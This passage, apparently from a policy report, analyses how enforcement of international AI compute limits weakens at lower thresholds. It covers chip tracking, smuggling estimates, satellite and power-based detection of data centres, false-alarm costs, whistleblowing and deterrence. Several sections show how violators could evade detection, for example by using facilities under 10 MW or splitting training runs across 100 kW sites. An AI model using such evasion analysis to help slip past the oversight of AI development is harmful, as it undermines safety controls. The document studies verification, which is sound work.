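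Scher and colleagues' draft agreement applies this approach to every step, from making the memory and processor to installing the finished chip in a declared facility. A plant that inspectors cannot monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Owners would give at least 14 days' notice before moving chips, even within one country. Members could normally sell chips to each other but not to anyone else.

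The draft is stricter about the machines that make chips. Even a transfer between two members would need the approval of the agreement's Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China. This is because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a country that built up a chip industry and then left the agreement could keep producing chips for much longer. The council could also cap annual production to stop members from stockpiling chips. If tracking proved impossible, Scher and colleagues would consider banning the production of AI chips. A ban would be easier to enforce, but it would also rule out all the beneficial uses of new chips.

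Chips could also help report where they are. Servers in known places would send a chip a message and time its reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location. The method may also reveal only a general location, which protects the owner's privacy but might not show that a chip had moved across town. Because the check is automatic, lowering the compute threshold would not make it more expensive.

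A chip that stops replying may be missing or just broken. If 1% of 20.2 million chips failed each year, inspectors would have to account for 202,000 failed chips annually, over 1,500 times as many as a 90-day run of 10^24 FLOP needs. Scher and colleagues therefore treat a broken chip as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction. Counting scrap this carefully is unnecessary at a limit of 10^27 FLOP, where a violator needs 129,000 chips, but at 10^24 FLOP about 129 supposedly dead chips could be enough.

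### How many missing chips an agreement can tolerate

Koopmanschap and Barten claim that there is no quantifiable cluster size at which tracking and transfer controls stop working. The enforcer follows each chip individually, so the procedure is the same at every threshold. They concede that a violator who needs fewer chips can acquire them more easily, but they don't think this makes the approach fail.

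They are right that the procedure stays the same. Its success, however, depends on how many chips go missing in total. A leak of 1,000 H100s is less than a tenth of what a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs and nearly eight times what a run of 10^24 needs. If a tracking system loses a share r of N chips, the lowest limit it can protect is roughly

lowest protected limit = r × N × FLOP per chip during the run

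The table applies this to 20.2 million H100s, each performing 7.8 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days. It assumes one violator gathers all the missing chips, so it is a worst case.

| Share of chips lost | H100s lost | Largest 90-day run they could complete |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 606,000 | 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 0.1% | 20,200 | 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 0.01% | 2,020 | 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 0.001% | 202 | 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP |

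Tracking therefore fails below some compute limit, but that limit depends on the loss rate, which an enforcer can lower by spending more. To protect a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the enforcer could lose no more than about one chip in 157,000. How quickly the cost rises as the limit falls depends on how much each tenfold cut in losses costs. The early cuts are probably cheap, since they require little more than keeping records that nobody keeps today. Later cuts would require investigating every discrepancy of a few dozen chips.

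The share of chip output that an agreement can tolerate losing also shrinks over time. If the limit falls threefold a year while chip output grows 2.5-fold, that share falls 7.5-fold a year. Each lost chip matters more as chips get faster. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU accelerators in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined capacity of 2 million H100s. At that rate, it ships 52 chips about every nine minutes, enough for a 90-day run of 10^24 FLOP.

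### Losses under US export controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so there is some evidence of how many chips escape a real control system. CNAS (2023), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security, guessed that hundreds or perhaps low thousands of chips would be smuggled in 2023. CNAS (2025) counted 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

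Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of how many chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025: 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. The paper estimates that smuggling rose from 169,000 chips in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025. Other analysts' estimates for those years are lower, at roughly 140,000 and 216,000, but all the intervals overlap widely.

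Epoch AI estimated the total number of smuggled chips in two ways. It added up the chips in alleged cases and scaled the sum up to account for undetected cases, which gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents. It also multiplied the number of sellers in China by the volume each might handle, which gave about 700,000. The similar results are somewhat reassuring, but the same chips probably appear in the evidence for both. The first method also depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators detect. Epoch AI's median estimate is 25%, based partly on analogies with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

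Many buyers share the 660,000 H100-equivalents. If one violator had them all, it could complete a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, more than any of the proposed agreements would allow, but the individual cases are a better guide to what one violator might obtain. Epoch AI lists 12, and by its estimates only one involves enough chips for a 90-day run of 10^27 FLOP. Two involve enough for 10^26, and nine involve enough for 10^25. The same nine are enough for 10^24, and a tenth, with the capacity of 126 H100s, falls just short. A regulator concerned only with runs of 10^26 FLOP could have concentrated on two cases, but at 10^25 it would have had to cover nine. Smaller cases probably attract less publicity, so the real increase in cases at low thresholds could be greater.

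Courts have not yet tested most of these allegations. In the largest case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Prosecutors explicitly claim in the indictment that $510 million worth reached China, although other passages suggest they believe at least half of the $2.5 billion worth did. The second-largest case rests on press reports, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of those chips reached China. Prosecution is also slow. Epoch AI notes a long gap between the US government's hold on shipments in the Supermicro case and the public indictment, whereas a forbidden training run could take only 90 days.

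Export policy can let more chips into China than smuggling does. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export control agency, that would permit limited sales to China. It cites a CNAS estimate that the rule's cap would allow about 900,000 H200-equivalents, more than Epoch AI's median estimate of all chips smuggled by the end of 2025. The post also expresses doubt that BIS has the resources to enforce the rule's conditions.

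Some of the weaknesses look fixable. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes that the US government certify chip distributors, require approved carriers that report to BIS, and replace paper shipping documents with digital ones. These measures would add a cost to every shipment, but that cost doesn't depend on how many FLOP a treaty allows.

An international agreement should lose a smaller share of chips than the export controls have. Today, selling the controlled chips is legal inside China, and nobody tracks every chip from the factory to its final rack. If China joined an agreement, its police could pursue buyers and its inspectors could help check the directory. But Epoch AI thinks tighter controls encouraged smuggling, and a treaty that restricted supply everywhere could do the same. If one violator could gather the missing chips,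 losses would have to be about 50 times lower than Epoch AI's median to protect a limit of 10^26 FLOP, and about 5,000 times lower to protect a limit of 10^24.

### When older factories begin to matter

Monitoring production is cheap only as long as a violator needs the best chips. Suppose an older factory can make a chip with a tenth of an H100's useful speed. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would take 129,000 of these chips, and a 90-day run of 10^24 FLOP would take 1,290. If each wafer yields 50 working chips, the larger run would require 2,580 wafers and the smaller one 26. A factory could hide 26 wafers among its ordinary production much more easily than 2,580.

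The cost jumps when this happens because several bottlenecks weaken together. Older production processes don't need EUV machines, so watching ASML's customers no longer reveals every relevant plant. A simpler chip might also do without high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. Scher and colleagues note that inspectors could at present recognise AI chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. If chips lacked that memory, inspectors would have to examine the designs of chips that look more ordinary.

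In 2023, Shavit counted fewer than two dozen plants able to produce chips at 14 nanometres or below. Scher and colleagues define advanced chips more broadly, as those made at 28 nanometres or below, and their draft would require authorisation to sell even non-AI advanced chips outside the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten compare this draft with seven other proposals, none of which controls exports of non-AI chips. But the draft doesn't restrict sales of non-AI chips between members, so it would need new rules if violators could use large numbers of them. Assuming two inspectors per plant, as before, every 100 older factories added to inspections would cost about €790 million a year.

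Koopmanschap and Barten agree that limits on factories weaken as the threshold falls, because a secret factory eventually becomes small and simple enough to build. They argue that these limits would not be the first to fail, since such a factory would still be bigger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied. That is a good argument about secret factories, but an existing factory that makes chips for cars has no need to hide. Inspectors know where it is and have to find out whether a small part of its output is going into something else.

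Controls on chipmaking equipment also become less useful as the limit falls. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains that US controls make it more expensive for China to produce chips at the massive scale frontier AI requires. But a violator that needs only 26 wafers can accept a very high cost per chip.

### Chips that people already own

Tracking from the factory cannot cover chips sold before it began. Shavit wrote in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features his scheme needs, and that governments might be unable to retrofit or even locate them. The current stock of AI chips is equivalent to about 20.2 million H100s. Governments will have more chips to find if they start tracking later.

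Shavit expects these older chips to become less important as newer ones improve. If output keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the chips sold before an agreement would make up about 40% of the world's computing power after one year and 16% after two. Scher and colleagues answer this kind of argument by saying that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. They are right about a limit set in FLOP, because 129 H100s can complete 10^24 FLOP in 90 days however many better chips exist elsewhere. Old chips can also become more dangerous for a while. If a quarter of them failed each year while algorithmic progress cut the compute needed for a dangerous run to a third, the rest could support 2.25 times as many such runs as the year before.

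According to Shavit, untracked chips therefore set a lower bound on the size of training run that anyone can verify. If a violator has 10,000 H100s that inspectors cannot locate, that bound is 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP for a 90-day run. A treaty could set a lower limit, but inspectors could not be sure that everyone was obeying it.

The 16-chip groups that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored create a similar problem, since under their draft governments need only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor the sale and aggregation of loose chips. Completing 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would take more than 800 such groups, and someone would probably notice that many. Nine groups could complete 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the draft, in the same time. The draft forbids owners from combining them, but enforcing that rule would require a much better record of who owns small numbers of chips.

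A government could pay owners to cooperate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests offering tax incentives or other support to universities and small companies that move their chips into large data centres. Buying the chips would also work for owners who came forward. A million H100s would cost $31 billion at their 2025 price, and probably less second-hand. Money would not help with owners who wanted to keep their chips secret.

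### Gaming computers and the cost of watching everyone

Consumer graphics cards are the last hardware that tracking would have to cover as the limit falls. They exchange data more slowly than data-centre accelerators do, so training one model across many of them is inefficient. Shavit therefore leaves them out, which is reasonable as long as a dangerous training run needs tens of thousands of H100s.

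If a consumer graphics card has a tenth of an H100's useful speed, and we ignore losses from slow connections, 10 million cards equal a million H100s. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would then take 129,000 cards for 90 days, and one of 10^24 FLOP would take 1,290. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites cryptocurrency mining as a precedent for pooling computers, and warns that preventing such pooling could cause major privacy problems. It predicts that whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would notice attempts to pool large amounts of consumer hardware. They seem likely to notice 129,000 cards but much less likely to notice 1,290, which one person could own.

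Eventually, one card could be enough to develop a dangerous capability. Running for a year at the assumed speed, it would perform about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. If the capability initially required 10^24 FLOP and that requirement fell threefold a year, it would reach the card's level in just over five years. Scher and colleagues use the same rate to argue that ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous if research continued. They doubt that anyone could monitor these computers, and think that doing so would be wrong even if it were possible. This is one of their main reasons for wanting to restrict AI research as well as chips.

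Shavit also rejects this kind of enforcement, writing that policing what individuals do on their personal computers would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". He deliberately designed his system so that it cannot prevent small training runs, which he sees as some protection against abuse by authoritarian governments. His lower bound is therefore partly a moral choice, and he would not want inspectors looking inside people's homes even if better technology let them detect smaller runs.

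The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the opposite choice in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He asks what a civilisation could do if a new technology let individuals or small groups cause mass destruction. He describes one possible system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software sends anything suspicious to a human officer. Bostrom writes that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, governments could monitor the whole world for less than 1% of global output, and that savings in ordinary law enforcement might repay the expense.

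For 8 billion people, $140 each comes to about $1.1 trillion a year, more than a thousand times the cost of the permanent data-centre inspectors described earlier. However, Bostrom only supposes that the technology might reach that price, and the estimate could be far too low if the software were slightly less accurate. If it wrongly flagged each person once every ten years, officers would have to check more than two million false alarms every day. The $140 also excludes the loss of privacy and the danger, which Bostrom acknowledges, that a government would use the system to suppress opposition. Shavit considers these harms alone enough to rule out a much milder scheme that would monitor only people's computers.

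## The cost of finding hidden facilities

Tracking AI accelerators from the factory does not help an enforcer find those that an owner hid before the agreement began or that went missing afterwards. The enforcer has to look for the buildings where they run. At first, lowering the threshold only makes this search more expensive. Somewhere below 10 MW, however, a data centre looks like an ordinary business from the outside, so the enforcer has to inspect nearly every building or accept that it will miss some facilities.

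Researchers with no special access can already find the largest sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features of AI data centres that stand out in satellite images: cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. When images aren't enough to locate a site, the researchers search for text such as planning permits, which often gives a more precise address. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* covers a site in Chester, Virginia, with a capacity of 88,000 H100-equivalents and 82 MW. The researchers could tell that one of its buildings was operating because moving cooling fans left coloured smears in the image.

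Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that by late 2025 this method had covered 13 large US sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 15% of the world's total. The average site had about 190,000. Most of the other 85% was left out because Epoch AI had looked mainly for very large sites, not because it is hidden. But 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* points out that state and local laws differ, so not all construction records are public even in the United States.

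### How the visible signs fade

Koopmanschap and Barten compare facilities of three sizes, and cooling equipment accounts for most of the difference in how easy they are to find. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 MW of heat, which it removes with tall cooling towers on the ground or with large water-cooled chillers, which are economical only above 5 to 10 MW. The building needs only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of large towers beside such a small building is unusual. An analyst still has to recognise the type of tower, because 3% of a million small buildings is 30,000 buildings with cooling towers.

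A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents, which draws about 1 MW, typically uses air-cooled chillers instead of cooling towers. These chillers are long boxes on the roof or beside the building, and hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-sized offices have them too. At 100 H100-equivalents, or 100 kW, the facility fits in a 12-metre container with a few ordinary air-conditioning units, of the kind that cool 43% of US commercial buildings.

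Electricity records become less useful in much the same way. A data centre draws nearly constant power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. A utility can easily see a constant load of 10 MW, but smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals also have one. So do cryptocurrency miners, who had 137 known sites in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. At 1 MW, the possible sources include cold stores and telephone exchanges, and at 100 kW they include many kinds of mid-sized business. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that inspectors may need more precise energy monitoring to catch smaller violations. More precise meters would help only if a small data centre used power differently from a supermarket's refrigerators, and according to Koopmanschap and Barten, the size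 and steadiness of the load would not distinguish them. An enforcer also needs the utility's cooperation to get the records, which in practice usually requires the cooperation of the government it suspects.

Infrared images show heat directly. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* describes them as particularly promising, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that a working data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day. The second paper rates both visual and infrared satellite monitoring as highly feasible within a year. It also says that satellites are unlikely to be able to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres, and might struggle to distinguish data centres from other industrial buildings. The feasibility rating means that governments could soon take and study the images, but it doesn't measure how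 often they would reach the right conclusion.

Smaller facilities also employ fewer people and attract less public attention, so they leave fewer permits, sales records and news reports. An enforcer therefore loses written and visual evidence at about the same facility sizes.

All these sizes are based on one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, but satellites and electricity meters detect heat and power, not computing capacity. If a future chip used half as much electricity for the same work, a 10 MW building would hold 20,000 H100-equivalents and could perform 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, compared with 7.8 × 10^25 for today's chips. So as chips become more efficient, the smallest training run that an enforcer can expect to detect grows, even though algorithmic progress means it needs to worry about smaller runs.

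### What image classifiers can find

The 10 MW figure depends heavily on one test of software that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to classify data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the software found every site in his sample above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

Four misses are weak evidence that the software can't find small sites, because software that could find half of them would still miss four in a row one time in 16. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the software might start to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a single study can show that detection works at 10 MW but can't establish the smallest facility anyone could detect. With more effort, researchers might find smaller ones, and intelligence agencies may have abilities they don't publish.

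*Is a pause enforceable?* (2026), a forum post by the two researchers about their paper, says a pause seems enforceable as long as a dangerous training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A violator willing to spend a year on a run of 10^26 FLOP could stay below that size, using only about 3,200 H100s. These would draw 3.2 MW, as much as the largest site that Clymer's software missed.

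*Infra-Bench CLS* (Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues, 2026) is newer and has a much larger sample, but it tests how well image models identify the type of facility shown in a satellite image, which is a different question. It covers seven pretrained models and 18,756 images of infrastructure from all seven continents. Data centres were among the easiest facilities to identify, with an F1 score of 77.6%. An F1 score combines the share of real data centres that a model recognises with the share of its "data centre" labels that are correct. Airports scored 85.3%, and several kinds of power facility scored below 50%.

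That is a good result for images with ten-metre pixels, but it doesn't show that a model could search a country. Every image showed infrastructure that volunteers had already marked on OpenStreetMap, so the models had to distinguish data centres from airports and wastewater plants, but not from warehouses and supermarkets. Guthrie and colleagues also included only facilities that cover at least one pixel, which excludes a 12-metre container. A 2,000-square-metre building covers about 20 pixels.

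Sharper images help most when an analyst already has an address. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) started from commercial records of very large data centres, converted their addresses to map coordinates and checked by eye whether each point fell on a plausible building. Its images had a resolution of three centimetres, but the paper warns that images can be out of date, that an address may belong to another building on the same campus, and that new sites may not appear at all. The IAEA similarly compares satellite images with what states have told it and uses them to plan nuclear inspections, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one of several methods for monitoring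 a future AI agreement.

### How false alarms multiply

Even a good detection method sometimes wrongly flags a building, and someone has to visit it. The number of these visits depends on how many similar buildings exist. Koopmanschap and Barten take their counts from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who estimated that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, with 70% confidence, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Pilz and Heim thought the first figure was probably too low, because their data omitted some corporate and Chinese facilities. They gave no count for data centres above 1 MW, but it must lie between the other two.

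The table is an illustration based on an assumed false-alarm rate of 1% and the IAEA's average cost of €51,000 per verification. A surprise visit to a suspicious building would probably cost more than a routine visit to a declared one.

| Innocent sites to rule out | Number of sites | Needless inspections | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres above 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | 3 to 13 | €150,000 to €660,000 |
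| Data centres above 1 MW | 1,325 to 30,000 | 13 to 300 | €660,000 to €15 million |
| Data centres above 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 | 100 to 300 | €5 million to €15 million |
| Ordinary buildings that could hold 0.1 MW | 1 million | 10,000 | €510 million |

The jump in the last row occurs because inspectors have many more buildings to rule out. At 10 MW, they can concentrate on data centres and a limited number of industrial sites, but at 0.1 MW, a hidden facility could be in any mid-sized commercial building, and the United States alone has millions of those. The 10,000 needless inspections would be more than three times the number of field verifications the IAEA carried out in 2022.

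Almost none of these inspections would find anything. If h is the number of hidden facilities, d the chance of flagging one, B the number of innocent buildings and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of flagged buildings that are hidden facilities = hd ÷ (hd + fB)

Suppose there is one hidden facility, and the method has a 90% chance of flagging it and a one in 100 chance of flagging any innocent building. About one flagged building in five would be the hidden facility if the search covered 335 innocent data centres, about one in 16 if it covered 1,325, and about one in 11,000 if it covered a million ordinary buildings. To limit needless inspections among the million buildings to 13, the number expected among 1,325 data centres, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 77,000.

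Combining two methods can greatly reduce false alarms. If images and electricity records each wrongly flag 1% of buildings, and their mistakes are independent, both will wrongly flag only 100 buildings in a million. The chance of flagging the hidden facility falls from 90% with one method to 81% with both, which seems a reasonable trade-off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the two methods as independent, but the mistakes may not be. A cold store, for example, has both large cooling equipment and a constant electricity load, so both methods could easily flag it wrongly.

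At 100 kW, d also falls, which is the larger problem. If a hidden facility has no outward feature that sets it apart, a detection method will flag it no more often than any other building, so screening works no better than choosing buildings at random. To have an even chance of finding one facility among a million buildings, inspectors would have to visit half a million of them, at a cost of about €26 billion. If each inspector checked one building a day and worked the IAEA average of 51 field days a year, finishing within a year would take about 9,800 inspectors, compared with the IAEA's current staff of around 275.

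Enough inspectors could in principle still find a 100 kW facility by entering every building, but they could no longer narrow the search. They would also have to repeat the inspections, since chips could be moved into a building after it was checked. Few governments would let foreign inspectors into half a million private buildings even once.

### The nuclear test-ban debate

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain faced a similar problem when they negotiated a ban on nuclear tests between 1958 and 1963. They could detect explosions in the atmosphere from far away. But an underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, and earthquakes become about ten times as common with each one-point drop in magnitude. The smaller the explosions a treaty banned, the more earthquakes could look like secret tests. In 1958, experts from both sides met in Geneva and proposed a worldwide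 network of monitoring stations. Even with that network, they expected roughly 20 to 100 earthquakes a year to look like underground explosions of about five kilotons.

Inspectors could settle a doubtful case by visiting the site, but the governments couldn't agree on how many visits to allow. By early 1963, the United States wanted seven a year and the Soviet Union, which suspected that inspectors would spy, offered no more than three. The treaty they signed that August avoided the dispute by leaving out underground tests. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each side could check compliance with its own instruments, and it provided for no inspections.

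A compute agreement could copy this solution by banning only runs that need a facility too large to overlook, which for now means runs of roughly 10^26 FLOP or more. However, the 1963 treaty could leave underground tests legal and still achieve one of its main aims, reducing radioactive fallout. A compute agreement with the same gap would permit the smaller runs that algorithmic progress is making more dangerous.

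Compute inspectors would have one advantage over the seismologists, who cannot know about earthquakes in advance. A government can require cold stores, factories and cryptocurrency miners to register their constant electricity loads, and inspectors could check a sample of these. That would reduce the number of unexplained buildings, but it would involve many businesses that have nothing to do with AI.

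### Training runs spread over several sites

The calculations so far assume that a violator keeps all its chips in one building, where they can exchange data quickly. Researchers are developing methods that let groups of chips work separately for longer and exchange less data, which weakens any limit on facility size.

The newsletter Import AI (2025) describes Google DeepMind's tests of one such method. Models with 35 million to 4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) scored about the same as with ordinary training, even when the groups exchanged heavily compressed data. The benefits grew with model size.

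Those models are small by the standards of the proposed agreements. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per parameter for each token, or piece of text, in the training data. If the largest model was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the usual ratio in such tests, its training took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP. A run at the 10^24 FLOP limit that Scher and colleagues propose would use about 500 times as much compute. The DeepMind result makes distributed training at that scale more plausible but doesn't show how much efficiency would be lost.

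A limit on facility size would work only if splitting a run across sites wasted a very large share of the computing. A 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP takes 1,290 H100s in one place, which draw about 1.3 MW. Split among sites of 100 H100s each, the same run would take 13 sites if no computing were wasted and 26 if half were. Wasting half would double the violator's hardware costs, but each site would still draw only 100 kW and look like an ordinary business.

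Using more sites also gives an enforcer more chances to find one. If each of the 26 sites had an independent 10% chance of discovery, the enforcer would have a 94% chance of finding at least one. At 1% each, the chance would be 23%. One discovery might lead to the rest, since the sites have to communicate and someone has to pay for them all. Spreading out a run therefore helps a violator most when the sites are so small that an enforcer has almost no chance of noticing any given one.

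### How far concealment moves the limit

The 10,000 figure applies to facilities that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that when operators deliberately conceal their facilities, an enforcer can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think a site at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They describe this range as very uncertain and don't say how likely such a site is.

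A hidden site in this range could complete a training run of 7.8 × 10^25 to 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Concealment could therefore raise the lowest limit that detection can protect about tenfold. A site at the upper end, with 100,000 H100s, could reach all of the proposed prohibitions within 90 days except the most permissive, 10^27 FLOP, which it could reach in 116 days. These figures assume today's chips and algorithmic efficiency, so the problem exists even before the threshold falls.

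The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic about finding chips. Its scenario *Plan A* imagines the United States and China agreeing to control AI development. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the group's estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, because most are in enormous data centres and customer records lead to many of the others. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the underlying estimate, which assumes that both countries act competently. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

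A 98.5% success rate would still miss 1.5% of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, or 303,000. One project with that many could complete 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, which is above every proposed limit. Even 0.1%, the bottom of the group's interval, would be enough for a run above 10^26 FLOP. Under both this optimistic estimate and the more pessimistic one from Koopmanschap and Barten, enough chips could therefore stay hidden to break a low compute limit. A fixed share also becomes a larger number of chips as the world's stock grows. The scenario's median for a secret project was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone detects it.

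The word "unambiguous" matters in the group's estimate. A government might have satellite images, electricity data and missing sales records that suggest a hidden project without proving it exists. If an agreement allowed inspections on suspicion, this evidence would be enough to send inspectors. Without that provision, it would lead to an argument like the one over earthquakes.

Treaty rules can make concealment harder. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests that parties make commitments modelled on the START nuclear arms treaties, agreeing to exchange data and not to interfere with each other's remote sensing. If an agreement also banned hiding any large group of chips, an enforcer that found a hidden building full of them wouldn't need to prove what the chips had been used for.

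### Whistleblowers and intelligence services

An informant can give an enforcer an address, which avoids most of the false-alarm problem. Even if only one tip in ten were true, an inspector following tips would find a violation far more often than one visiting flagged buildings at random, of which just one in 11,000 is the hidden facility. Baker and colleagues also recommend looking beyond chips to the many other specialised components in data centres, because their suppliers' public statements and private records could reveal an undeclared site. They expect satellite images, news reports and social media posts to work best when inspectors can follow them up on the ground.

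The chance of a tip depends on how many people know about a secret project. Suppose each of them has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With 200 people, the chance that at least one reports it is 87%. With 20 it falls to 18%, and with five to 5%. These numbers are only an illustration, and real colleagues influence each other. A government can also lower the 1% by choosing loyal staff or frightening them, while rewards and safe asylum could raise it. If each of five people had a 10% chance of reporting the project, the chance of at least one report would be 41%.

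Whistleblowing becomes less effective as clusters shrink, though there is no obvious size at which it stops working. A container of chips can look exactly like a container of refrigeration equipment, but the people who installed it know what it holds, though they may not know that the installation is illegal. A technician who maintains 100 chips may not know what the owner is training, and at that scale the owner could do much of the work alone.

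Intelligence services can look for the organisation behind a project as well as its building. They might notice unusual purchases, or researchers who stop publishing. The cost of this work depends more on how many organisations they have to watch than on how many buildings exist. This helps when only a few governments and large companies could cross the threshold. The advantage shrinks as the threshold falls, because each tenfold drop multiplies the number of capable actors by an estimated 3 to 10.

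Some kinds of intelligence do little to narrow the search. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a training cluster's external network traffic to give at most a weak signal, because the distinctive traffic stays inside the facility. Sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions have to be near the building, so they are useful for confirming a suspicion about a particular site rather than for searching a whole country.

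It is not publicly known how small a facility the best intelligence services could find. The think tank IFP recommends that US intelligence agencies develop and deploy ways to monitor AI compute unilaterally, which suggests that it considers their present methods inadequate. Secret methods also create a problem within an agreement, because a government that learns of a hidden facility from an informant may not want to show its evidence to the other parties, who may then see the accusation as a political move. An on-site inspection can solve this if the accused government lets inspectors in quickly, because they can confirm what is in the building without revealing who reported it.

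Astral Codex Ten argues that states that don't trust each other can't make agreements once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. The data centres that Clymer's software missed in his sample included a 0.5 MW university cluster. At one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, a cluster of that size could complete 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, nearly four times what Scher and colleagues would allow.

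## Deterring violations when many actors could commit them

An enforcer can't count on finding hidden facilities much smaller than 10 MW, so a low compute limit depends partly on actors choosing to obey it. As the limit falls, more actors are able to break it. Most of them would never want to break the agreement, but one violator might be enough to defeat it.

### How small risks add up

A willing actor would cross the threshold if it could and expected to gain. Most actors that could cross it are probably unwilling, since companies and universities rarely set out to break serious laws. Lowering the threshold gives some already willing actors the means to cross it, without changing anyone's intentions.

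Actors may be willing to violate a limit without being malicious. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed worse, and it likens several powers taking that risk to global Russian roulette. If three powers each took an independent 10% risk, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 27%.

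Suppose that each of n capable actors has the same chance q of breaching the agreement in a given year, and that they decide independently. The chance of at least one breach is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^n

| Capable actors | Chance of a breach in a year, at 1% each | Chance per actor that keeps the total at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.05% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.105% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 0.0105% |

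To keep the total chance of a breach at 10%, each actor's chance must fall almost exactly in inverse proportion to the number of actors. At 1% each, the 12 developers known to have trained models above 10^25 FLOP would produce an 11% chance of a breach, and the estimated 37 to 62 developers above 10^24 FLOP would produce a 31% to 46% chance. Adding years raises the risk in the same way as adding actors, so ten actors over ten years carry the same 63% risk as 100 actors in one year. Scher and colleagues want their agreement to last for decades if necessary.

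Not every breach would defeat an agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, an existing model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times their proposed limit, so a run of that size isn't enough to cause a catastrophe with the methods used so far. The deterrence calculation matters most once algorithmic progress has lowered the compute needed for dangerous capabilities to the legal limit.

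Actors probably wouldn't decide independently either. Suppose each of 100 actors has a 0.1% chance of a breach in nine calm years out of ten, and a 9.1% chance in the tenth, when a crisis makes everyone afraid of falling behind. The average is still 1% a year. The chance of at least one breach in a randomly chosen year is 19%, down from 63% when actors decide independently with a constant 1% chance. But in a crisis year there would be about nine breaches at once, too many for an enforcer equipped to handle one case at a time.

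Differences in ability also lower the overall chance of a breach. If 10 of the 100 actors each had a 1% chance of a successful breach and the other 90, who are less skilled, each had a 0.1% chance, the chance of at least one would be 17%. Differences in willingness, however, raise the overall chance. If one actor in 100 is certain to commit a breach and the other 99 never would, the average is 1% but the chance of a breach is 100%. The most determined capable actor is therefore a greater threat than the average one, and each drop in the threshold makes it more likely that someone very determined is also capable.

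### When a violation stops paying

An enforcer can make a breach unattractive to an actor who weighs costs and benefits. Let p be the chance that the enforcer detects the breach in time to act, F the penalty and B the gain from a breach that goes undetected. A violation doesn't pay when the expected penalty exceeds the expected gain:

pF > (1 − p)B

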